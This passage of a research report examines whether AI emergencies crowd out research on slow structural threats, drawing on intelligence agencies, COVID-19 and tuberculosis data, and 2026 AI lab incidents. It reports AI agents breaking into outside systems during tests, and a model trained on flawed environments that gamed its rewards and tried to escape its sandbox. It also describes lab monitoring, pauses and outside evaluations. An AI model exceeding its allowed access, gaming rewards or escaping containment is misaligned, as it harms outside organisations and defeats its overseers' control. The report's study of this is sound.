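The closest parallel between the agencies and AI safety is probably the shortage of experienced people. AI safety is also adding newcomers faster than it can supervise them, and structural research has very few senior people. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, said American agencies had gone without strategic work for so long that most of their analysts no longer knew how to do it. If structural researchers spent ten years on AI emergencies, the field could lose its skills in the same way. In the inequality for safe waiting, this would lengthen R, the time needed to find a remedy, because people freed from emergency work would first have to learn the subject with hardly anyone to teach them.

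Political pressure could also affect both fields similarly. A government that misses a terrorist attack faces an inquiry within months, but few people notice when a long-range study goes unwritten. The same is likely to be true of an AI-driven cyberattack and an unwritten study of how states will treat citizens they no longer tax. Research on gradual disempowerment also covers who holds power over governments and AI companies, so a team inside either could lose its protection if its findings were unwelcome. Exempting the team from emergency work would not prevent this, as the end of the Strategic Futures Group suggests.

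AI safety has an advantage over American intelligence because its researchers have many employers. Almost all American intelligence analysts work for one government, which can reassign them or close their office. The people responsible for stopping break-ins at an AI company have no such power over the structural researchers at Charles University in Prague. In this respect, part of the safety field already resembles the independent institute that the White House turned down in 2005. But one foundation probably supplies more than half of the field's grants, and if it decided to put emergencies first, the institutes' independence would protect them much less.

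Work on acute and slow threats probably overlaps less in AI safety than in emergency management. Ambulances and hospitals are useful after both a bombing and a flood, but a team that can trace an intruder through a computer network can contribute little to constitutional protections for citizens without jobs. GAO's list suggests that terrorism grants could also help with hurricanes, but preparing for acute AI threats may help less with slow ones.

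The largest difference between these agencies and the AI safety field is AI labour. The WMD Commission hoped software would relieve overloaded analysts by translating and sorting documents. It cited a 1994 study in which analysts had to scan 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day to find reports worth writing about. But the agencies had often introduced tools that analysts did not adopt because they were used to working another way, and none of the tools could write a good long-range assessment. If AI systems learn to do structural research, a safety field could assign thousands of copies to it even during a crisis. Officials would still have to read the results and act on them, and Heidenrich thought the typical reader of intelligence was so busy that "long term" usually meant months, weeks or even days.

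## Medical research and disease control during COVID-19

COVID-19 is probably the best-measured case of an emergency drawing researchers away from other work. Surveys, databases of papers and patient counts all show what happened to that work. They are hard to interpret because the pandemic also closed laboratories, schools and clinics, which would have disrupted other research even if no scientists had switched to studying the virus.

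### New research projects

*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of scientists in the United States and Europe in April 2020 and January 2021. Across the two surveys, 6,982 heads of research projects replied. In April 2020 they were working about 7 hours a week less than before the pandemic, but by January 2021 the gap had shrunk to about 2 hours.

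The scientists surveyed were still starting fewer new projects than before the pandemic. About 9% said they had started none in 2019, compared with about 27% in 2020. Roughly a third had done some research on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in their output. The others reported working 5% less, publishing 9% fewer papers, submitting 15% fewer and starting 36% fewer projects. The loss was largest at the earliest stage of research, so it would take years to show up in journals.

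A rough calculation shows how far new research on other subjects could have fallen. Scientists in the survey normally started about three projects a year, and those who did not work on COVID-19 started about one fewer in 2020. A group of 300 scientists would normally start 900 projects a year. If 100 of them worked on COVID-19 in 2020, those 100 would still start 300 projects and the other 200 would start 400 instead of 600, for a total of 700. If half of the 100 scientists' 300 projects were about COVID-19 (an invented figure), only 550 new projects would be about anything else, 39% fewer than normal.

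In this example, 200 of the 350 missing projects belong to scientists who did not move to emergency work. Simple crowding out, in which work disappears because the people doing it have moved, does not easily explain those 200.

Scientists chose whether to answer the survey, so those with a bad year to report may be overrepresented. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a new project.

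### Published papers and old grants

Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, looked for displacement in 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020. They sorted the papers by 28,318 subject terms and measured how closely each term was related to COVID-19 by the share of its 2020 papers that also carried a COVID-19 term. For loss of taste, a COVID-19 symptom, the share was 96%.

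Research output on the terms most closely related to COVID-19 rose about 6.5 times. Output on unrelated terms fell by 10 to 12%, or by 16 to 19% when each paper is weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Publications from clinical trials on unrelated terms fell by 24%.

Riccaboni and Verginer conclude that COVID-19 displaced other research. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in related topics with the change in unrelated ones. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much the related topics gained, but they measure the fall in unrelated topics only by comparing one year with the next. That fall includes the effects of closed laboratories and overworked reviewers as well as any displacement. For example, papers on COVID-19 trials made up just 2.5% of all trial papers in 2020, too few to explain a 24% drop in other trial papers by replacing them.

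Other counts show an increase. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Gao and colleagues, used a database covering all fields and found that scientists published more papers in 2020 than in 2019, even excluding those on COVID-19. *One-Year In* (2022) found that genetics papers unrelated to the virus rose by about 3%. These results can be compatible with those of Riccaboni and Verginer, who give small and large topics equal weight, because many small topics can shrink while the total grows. The growth is also not very reassuring, since much of what appeared in 2020 came from research that scientists had finished earlier.

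Riccaboni and Verginer counted papers that listed a grant already in use before 2019, which therefore could not have been awarded for COVID-19. On the topics most closely related to the disease, the number of such papers roughly tripled. Scientists apparently paid for much of their early work on the virus with grants meant for something else. Some may have listed an old grant only because it paid for their laboratory, so the number of diverted projects is uncertain. But researchers can evidently shift existing money to an emergency before any funder decides to move it. An AI safety grant with loosely defined aims would be just as easy to redirect.

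### Closed laboratories and other disruption

The pandemic certainly displaced some medical research. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on research activities*, a survey of Italian academics, cites a preliminary estimate that over 1,500 academic trainees in the United Kingdom moved entirely from research to treating patients. These trainees were doctors, so they already had the skills hospitals needed.

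The same survey cites figures that better fit laboratory closures as the cause. Early in the pandemic, laboratory scientists lost up to 40% of their productivity, compared with an average of 24% among academics generally. But Gao and colleagues found that by the end of 2020, new projects had fallen about equally in every field, including those that require only a computer. This suggests that closures were no longer the main obstacle. Women and parents of young children reported the biggest falls. These patterns suggest that childcare and the loss of conversations with colleagues, which affected theorists as well as chemists, contributed to the decline.

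Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, tested for displacement more directly. They reasoned that if COVID-19 took money, staff and equipment from other work, it should have taken the most from medical research, which uses similar resources. They compared the number of papers published each year from 2015 to 2021 on various diseases and on non-medical subjects. Publication rates dropped abruptly in both groups, and medical research did not fare worse. They note that stronger effects of the pandemic may have hidden any displacement, or that it may appear later.

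Together, the studies suggest that general disruption reduced scientific work more than moving researchers to COVID-19 did. The 36% fall in new projects is therefore a poor estimate of what an AI emergency would do to research on slow threats. A break-in at an AI company would not close universities or send researchers' children home from school, but a long blackout might. Those closures would interrupt research on slow threats even if nobody asked the researchers to help with the emergency.

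### Tuberculosis diagnoses and deaths

The consequences are easier to see in disease control, because health ministries count patients every year. Tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs, resembles a slow threat in that the effects of neglect can take a long time to show. A person with untreated TB infects others, who may fall ill weeks or decades later.

These figures come from WHO's *Global tuberculosis report 2024* (2024), WHO being the World Health Organization, the United Nations health agency.

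| Year | People newly diagnosed with TB | Estimated deaths from TB |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.1 million | 1.34 million |
| 2020 | 5.8 million | 1.40 million |
| 2021 | 6.4 million | 1.42 million |
| 2022 | 7.5 million | 1.32 million |
| 2023 | 8.2 million | 1.25 million |

TB diagnoses fell, but just as many people were ill, so fewer of them were getting treatment. Close to half of people with untreated TB die of it, whereas the recommended drugs cure about 85% of patients.

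According to Philstar (2023), WHO estimated that the disruption caused nearly half a million extra TB deaths between 2020 and 2022. EBSCO's *Tuberculosis Interrupted* explains that the estimate compares actual deaths with those expected if the earlier decline had continued. In the table, deaths in 2020 and 2021 exceed the 2019 level by only 140,000 altogether. Most of the half million extra deaths are therefore due to the lost decline, and a comparison with 2019 alone would miss them.

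Part of the cause was that COVID-19 drew resources away from TB. WHO's *COVID-19 pandemic and TB* (2021) reports that spending on TB services fell from $5.8 billion in 2019 to $5.3 billion in 2020. WHO also advised countries to use their TB programmes' experience with rapid testing and contact tracing against COVID-19. The advice was sensible, but the people best able to find TB patients were also among the most useful in the emergency.

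Patients also stayed away from clinics because of lockdowns, fear of catching the virus there, or fear of being shunned for a cough. TB diagnoses fell by 18% while spending fell by about 9%, so money was probably not the main problem. An emergency on this scale did not force every country to neglect the disease. Although diagnoses fell by 37% in the Philippines and 25% in India, they fell by only 2.5% in WHO's African region. In Nigeria they were higher in both 2020 and 2021 than before the pandemic, according to WHO's *COVID-19 and TB*.

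Antibiotic resistance is another slow health problem, and WHO tracks one form of it, drug-resistant TB. The number of people starting treatment for drug-resistant TB fell by 15% in 2020. Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026) reports that only 42% of people who developed resistance to rifampicin, a main TB drug, received treatment in 2025. The figure for the closest comparable group in 2023 was 44%, so most patients were going without treatment well after the emergency.

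### How long the recovery took

Yearly tuberculosis (TB) diagnoses passed their 2019 level in 2022, three years after the last normal year, and deaths fell below theirs the same year. Making up for the missed patients took longer. Health services made 2 million fewer diagnoses in 2020 and 2021 than they would have at a steady 7.1 million a year. They exceeded that level by a total of 1.5 million over the next two years and made up the rest of the shortfall in 2024, by which time some of the patients missed in 2020 had died. They diagnosed 8.3 million people in 2024, according to WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025). This timing roughly agrees with Peter Sands (2025), head of the Global Fund, an international financier of TB programmes, who said recovery took four years.

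New TB cases were still rising after diagnoses had recovered. WHO estimates that 10.1 million people fell ill in 2020 and 10.8 million in 2023. Population growth explains most of the increase from 2022 to 2023, but WHO had predicted in 2021 that cases would rise late because the infection spreads slowly. The number of new cases in 2020 therefore showed hardly any of the damage.

In the latest estimates, tuberculosis deaths fell from 1.18 million in 2024 to 1.13 million in 2025 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). WHO revises past years in each edition, so these numbers do not continue the table exactly. Deaths in 2025 were 35% below their 2015 level, a milestone that WHO had set for 2020.

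COVID-19 explains only part of the five-year delay. WHO's 2024 report put tuberculosis deaths in 2023 at 23% below the 2015 level, which implies about 1.62 million deaths in 2015. By 2019 deaths had fallen only about 17% from that level, with one year left to reach the 35% target, so governments were going to miss it even without the pandemic. As with long-term analysis at American intelligence agencies, the neglect began before the emergency and continued after it.

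The record on childhood vaccination is similarly mixed. In 2020, coverage with the TB vaccine fell by 5% or more in 31 countries. In 2025, 85% of infants worldwide received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, still one percentage point below 2019 (UNICEF, 2026). In lower-income countries, coverage with the first dose of that vaccine had returned to its 2019 level of 88%, according to Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation*. But global coverage has stayed within the same narrow range since 2009, and at that level 13.5 million children still went without a single vaccine in their first year.

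### What medicine gained from the emergency

The emergency also produced tools that remained useful after it. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in record time, some of them using messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a protein from the virus. This method was already under development, but the pandemic brought funding for large trials and factories. In 2024 American regulators approved Moderna's messenger RNA vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus. Without the pandemic, people working on other infections might have waited many more years for proof that the method worked.

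Researchers also formed new partnerships. Gao and colleagues found that, compared with 2019, the share of co-author pairs working together for the first time was about 40% higher on COVID-19 papers and about 5% lower on other papers. Some of the new partnerships presumably continued on other subjects, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

Attention to future pandemics lasted long enough to produce an international agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. By then, support was weakening in the United States. That August, the US health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. WHO (2025) cited reports that the government had ended some 2,100 health research grants, worth $9.5 billion. These were political decisions, so fading memories of the pandemic cannot fully explain them.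 Still, funding that begins during a crisis may continue only while the government is willing to provide it.

Little of the new money seems to have reached TB research, which received $1.0 billion in 2022 and $1.2 billion in 2023, against a target of $5 billion a year. The US National Institutes of Health supplied 34% of the 2023 total, so American cuts threaten TB research as well.

An AI emergency could help work on slow threats in similar ways. If a government built a system to record AI agents' decisions so it could trace attacks, it could also use the system to see how much authority officials were handing over to AI. Messenger RNA was useful against RSV because RSV, like COVID-19, needed a vaccine. Work on slow AI threats would likewise benefit only from emergency tools that happen to fit those threats.

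### Delay and permanent loss

Researchers started less new work, which slow threats need most, even as the total number of papers grew. A funder who wanted to know whether AI emergencies were crowding out structural research should therefore count new projects and new recruits, because the number of papers would stay high for a year or two while researchers finished existing projects.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question, so it is unknown whether scientists made up for the missing projects. Some disruption did last. Mayowski, Meagher and colleagues (2022), in *Continued impact of COVID-19 pandemic on clinical and translational science early-career researchers*, found that 74% of participants reported several effects on their research in both 2020 and 2021. In late 2020, researchers at a British institute expected their own advances to arrive six months late and major advances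 for patients almost a year and a half late, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020*. They expected the wider delay to be longer because scientists depend on one another's results. These were guesses made during the disruption, and projects that nobody started in 2020 may have started in 2022.

TB services had two advantages in their recovery that work on gradual disempowerment would lack. First, they already had tests and drugs, so staff knew what to do once clinics reopened and patients returned. Researchers returning to gradual disempowerment would have no tested remedy and few experienced colleagues. Second, the COVID-19 emergency subsided within about three years, whereas the crowding-out argument is most worrying if AI emergencies keep coming.

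The delay killed people, but TB remained curable, and a patient diagnosed in 2024 can take the same drugs they would have taken in 2020. Lock-in would make a delay of the same length much more serious. The inequality for safe waiting counts recovery time against the years left before lock-in, so if recovery takes four years and only three remain, the field recovers too late.

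## What AI companies moved during the incidents of 2026

In 2026 the AI companies had emergencies of their own. In mid-July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model. Meta and Google models also reached outside organisations during tests. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet.

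The number of known incidents grew partly because companies started looking for them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but nobody noticed it for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Representative Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. OpenAI also reviewed its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Similarly, more testing uncovered more work in Black and Repenning's simulated company. The rise in reported incidents is therefore a poor measure of how fast the danger grew, but every incident discovered takes staff time, even if it happened months ago.

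### Pauses and delays

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they badly wanted to do. Much of it was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and two OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The length of the September pause comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

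| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL training environments | About a month |
| April | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Resumed one at a time after checks |
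| After the July break-in | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Riskier RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

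That November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had earlier paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that previous tests had missed. This pause came before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

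It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the break-in. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The same day Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said that everything the company was doing was intended to prevent another incident like Hugging Face, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. It thought that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards for such a model, so some of the delay would probably have happened without any incident.

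Some of the emergency work has become permanent. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools, and in August it estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as running the models. A serious alert also pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

OpenAI added to this workload in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. Somebody has to write each document and somebody else should check it, so the acute demand in the workforce model may stay high after an incident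 ends, although the same precautions could make the next incident smaller.

### Where the labour came from

Anthropic made the largest reassignment with a published number, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also moved researchers from reinforcement learning and pretraining to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer.

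Anthropic began moving the 150 engineers in early April, more than three months before it knew about its own incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so Anthropic tried to prevent an emergency by moving people who had been building products and more capable models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as news from the end of August, when Anthropic described it.

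McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025, so the 150 engineers Anthropic moved equal about 14% of that field. In the workforce model, the move adds 150 people to both the field and acute demand, so the number left for slow threats does not change. In the earlier invented examples, everyone who responds to an emergency already works on safety. AI companies can also draw on their large product teams, whose skills are useful in security work.

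This reserve has limits. A product engineer can help isolate a computer network, but finding out why a model ignored a warning takes an alignment researcher, and there are far fewer alignment researchers. Companies may also be less willing to give up new features if emergencies continue for years.

The 150 engineers would also lower the share of the field working on slow threats, even if nobody had left that work. A drop in that share after an emergency would therefore be weak evidence of crowding out.

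OpenAI gave less detail. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for TIME that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told him that this included significant computing power and a significant number of researchers, who went to alignment research and monitoring, according to the newsletter The Deep View. Altman did not say publicly how many researchers moved or which teams they left. OpenAI had paused some of its training runs, so the researchers most likely came from the people who normally work on those runs.

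OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority for computing power when it moved its research into more secure environments. Computing power therefore shifted from capabilities research to technical safety research. Research on how states will treat citizens they no longer tax needs little computing power, so the decision had little effect on it.

The incidents could still have crowded out work on slow threats inside the companies. Anthropic says its security effort took precedence over other work, "including research", where necessary, but does not say which research. Its economists may have lost the help of engineers who collected data for them, or the attention of executives who would have read their results. No published account mentions either loss, but a company would have little reason to disclose one.

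### Anthropic's unchecked training environments

In the months before the incidents, Anthropic appears to have experienced something like the firefighting in Repenning's model, in which neglecting early work causes defects later.

RL needs thousands of practice tasks, each in its own software environment. Some environments contain mistakes that let a model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic had automatic checks for such mistakes, but a person had to decide each case they flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

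Warning signs had already appeared. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt the checking process and asked the environments' creators to repair them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Even afterwards, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

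To see how much such mistakes matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to escape its isolated test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several released models, and none misbehaved as much.

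The experiment is evidence that careless preparation can produce emergencies later. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 2026 incidents, because a training set made entirely of faulty environments is much worse than one in which about a tenth are faulty. Anthropic suspects that the mistakes it failed to remove contributed to its incidents, but it has not finished investigating. It has also admitted that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

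The early work that fell behind at Anthropic was technical quality control. More of it might well prevent break-ins, so even a company that cares only about emergencies has a reason to fund it. Anthropic does not blame competition for how fast it produced new environments, but a company with no rivals would have found it much easier to wait for its reviewers. If competition did cause quality control to fall behind, people working to slow the race could have prevented some of these emergencies, as in the loop between racing and incidents described earlier.

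### Teams that study the economy and society

Anthropic expanded this kind of research shortly before the emergencies. In March 2026 it founded the Anthropic Institute, led by company co-founder Jack Clark. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the institute's questions, including how AI could affect jobs, how companies should choose the values of AI systems, and how to govern AI that improves itself. The institute's stated purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic learns as it builds AI and to work with outsiders on the risks.

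The institute began with about 30 people from three existing groups, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. One studies AI's effects on jobs and the economy, another studies how people use AI, and the third, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what AI systems can do. Anthropic said it was combining and expanding the three groups.

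Thirty people is a lot for this subject. The crude count from McAleese's lists was 15 to 57 people working on slow structural threats in the whole field. But the institute's 30 include the Frontier Red Team, much of whose work concerns acute threats such as cyberattacks. A study of how office workers use Claude this year is also quite different from a study of whether citizens will keep their leverage over the state.

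The merger could make it easier for acute crises to crowd out work on slow threats. The economists and the people who test for dangerous capabilities now share a leader and presumably a budget, and during a crisis the testing may get most of the leader's attention and the money. Clark also signed the July letter about slowing AI development, so his attention was partly elsewhere. On the other hand, the economists now work beside people who know early what AI will soon be able to do. There seems to be no public headcount from after July to show which effect was larger.

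Anthropic's published safety priorities already leaned towards acute threats. The company says it most needs to improve in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The first three mostly concern theft, misuse and models that cause harm on their own. Policy could include the economy and the state, but Anthropic describes it only as a path for governments to manage AI risks. Anthropic introduced its safety roadmaps in February, before any of the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain this emphasis.

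OpenAI, by contrast, had been closing teams since 2024. That year it dissolved Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Early in 2026 it also closed its Mission Alignment unit, the Italian news agency Adnkronos reports in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. AGI Readiness was probably the closest of the three to structural research. All three closures came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the emergency did not cause them.

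Accounts differ on whether a fourth team, OpenAI's Preparedness team, still exists. The team assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved it in July and divided its work among other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). In both accounts, separate leaders now cover these risks.

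The reported motive was commercial. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. If the report is right, a team that worked mainly on acute threats stopped being a separate team in the same month as the company's worst security incident. Commercial pressure can evidently take people and status from work on acute threats too, and work on slow threats would face the same pressure even in a year without crises.

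OpenAI also lost its ethics chief, its chief futurist and a safety leader in the summer, though none of the reports connects their departures to emergency work. In October David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, as Mowshowitz noted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. An emergency may therefore shrink a company's safety staff, because people who learn how badly things are going may leave. Some of them could take up structural work elsewhere, though Robinson has so far mostly called for changes in company culture.

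Much less is public about Google DeepMind. Matt Botvinick, an early Anthropic Institute hire, used to work there, but one person's move is almost no evidence about the size of DeepMind's teams. Shah and colleagues explained in 2025 why they left structural risks out of their safety plan, and the reason they gave was unrelated to emergencies.

### The letter and the essay about racing

The incidents also coincided with much greater attention to one structural problem. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for government help to build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

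Racing fits DeepMind's description of a structural risk, because no single company can end it by changing its own behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. In August Anthropic said that even its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

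It is unclear how much of this attention the emergencies caused. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to slow down so that society could prepare. But two OpenAI researchers who signed the letter gave reasons that do not depend on any incident. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Alex Zhao feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks because they were afraid of falling behind. People with these views would probably have signed in a year without emergencies, though fewer colleagues might have joined them.

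The dates give limited support to the view, held by some people in the industry, that the letter caused the training pauses of August. Anthropic had moved its engineers in April, and OpenAI started restricting its research runs immediately after the attack. The companies had strong reasons of their own to stop, but the letter may have made it easier for them to announce their pauses, and perhaps to extend them.

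More proposals followed in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules in an essay published the same weekend as OpenAI's account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research. A few days later, OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally.

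The attention to racing is a counterexample to the simplest version of crowding out, in which an emergency leaves nobody with time for structural problems. But racing was more likely to get attention than other structural problems, because it is the one most closely tied to break-ins and the people who discussed it had just seen what an insufficiently tested model could do. A cyberattack gives an executive much less reason to think about the wage tax base or who writes most of what people read.

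A slower race might still help with those problems by giving people more time. It would delay lock-in, but it could also prolong the acute period, because companies would spend more years developing dangerous models before they had reliable safeguards. Anyone waiting for the emergencies to end would gain only if the slowdown delayed lock-in by more than it prolonged the acute period.

By November the most concrete result was more work on acute threats. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,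 Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the access fell short of what Altman had promised.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, which is two person-years of work. These organisations already specialised in testing and understanding AI models, so the agreements probably took nobody away from work on the economy, the state or culture. But the same few groups are getting many requests. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and examined OpenAI's internal systems with Redwood Research, and Anthropic planned to have it review the Claude incidents too. Measuring how much authority companies hand over to AI would require similar access and some of the same skills, so anyone starting this work would have to recruit from people who are already busy.

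## The UK AI Security Institute's choice of priorities

Addressing structural risks often requires new norms and institutions, which a government is better placed to provide than an AI company. The British government runs what it calls the world's largest state team for AI safety and security research, which has grown quickly since 2023.

### What the institute was for in 2023

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started that spring with £100 million. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from sudden advances in AI. The institute would test whether AI systems could help people who want to do harm, how strong their safeguards were, whether humans could lose control of them, and how they affected society. The societal impacts included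 manipulation, biased outputs, loss of privacy, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.

Parts of this plan came close to addressing slow structural threats. The government suggested that the institute might learn to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society", and the minister's foreword warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands. The foreword also mentioned rapid change in the labour market, but none of the four areas covered the economy.

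In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. By June 2026 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

### The change of name

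Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

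Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement published by the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. This is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among what to test for. Kyle may still have been right about the researchers' daily work, since none of the 25 posts on the institute's blog from before the renaming was mainly about bias, judging by their titles and summaries.

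Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said the government appeared to be turning from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact also objected.

The government presented the change as part of its plan for economic growth, on the theory that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it. It did not cite an AI emergency. The decision therefore looks more like the reorganisation that ended the Strategic Futures Group than like crowding out.

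It is also unclear how much the change reduced work on slow threats. Kasirzadeh would count discrimination among the disruptions that weaken a society over time. But for someone mainly worried about a permanent loss of human influence, the change made very little difference, since the institute had hardly started work on that.

### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk. Four mostly concern acute threats: cyber misuse, science that could help build weapons, other criminal misuse, and AI systems that escape human control. The other two are societal resilience and human influence, which covers persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

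The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so the institute expanded into the subject after the government had narrowed the institute's public mission. The researchers planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, and to model risks such as overreliance on AI, economic instability caused by labour market changes, and the mass spread of AI-written content. These are slow threats, but the list also includes faster ones, such as AI agents that destabilise a market by reacting to one another.

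The cyber team already had more than 80 automated tests, while the societal resilience team had mostly described its plans. When the AI Security Institute explained that July why it had created the societal resilience team, its examples included chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm, AI tools undermining learning in schools, and operators of critical infrastructure who might rely on wrong outputs. It also filed an article about future AI-enabled crime under societal resilience. The label therefore covers more acute work than it suggests.

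The institute says it favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to study. Gradual disempowerment could meet all three conditions, but none of the six areas is about it.

### A count of blog posts

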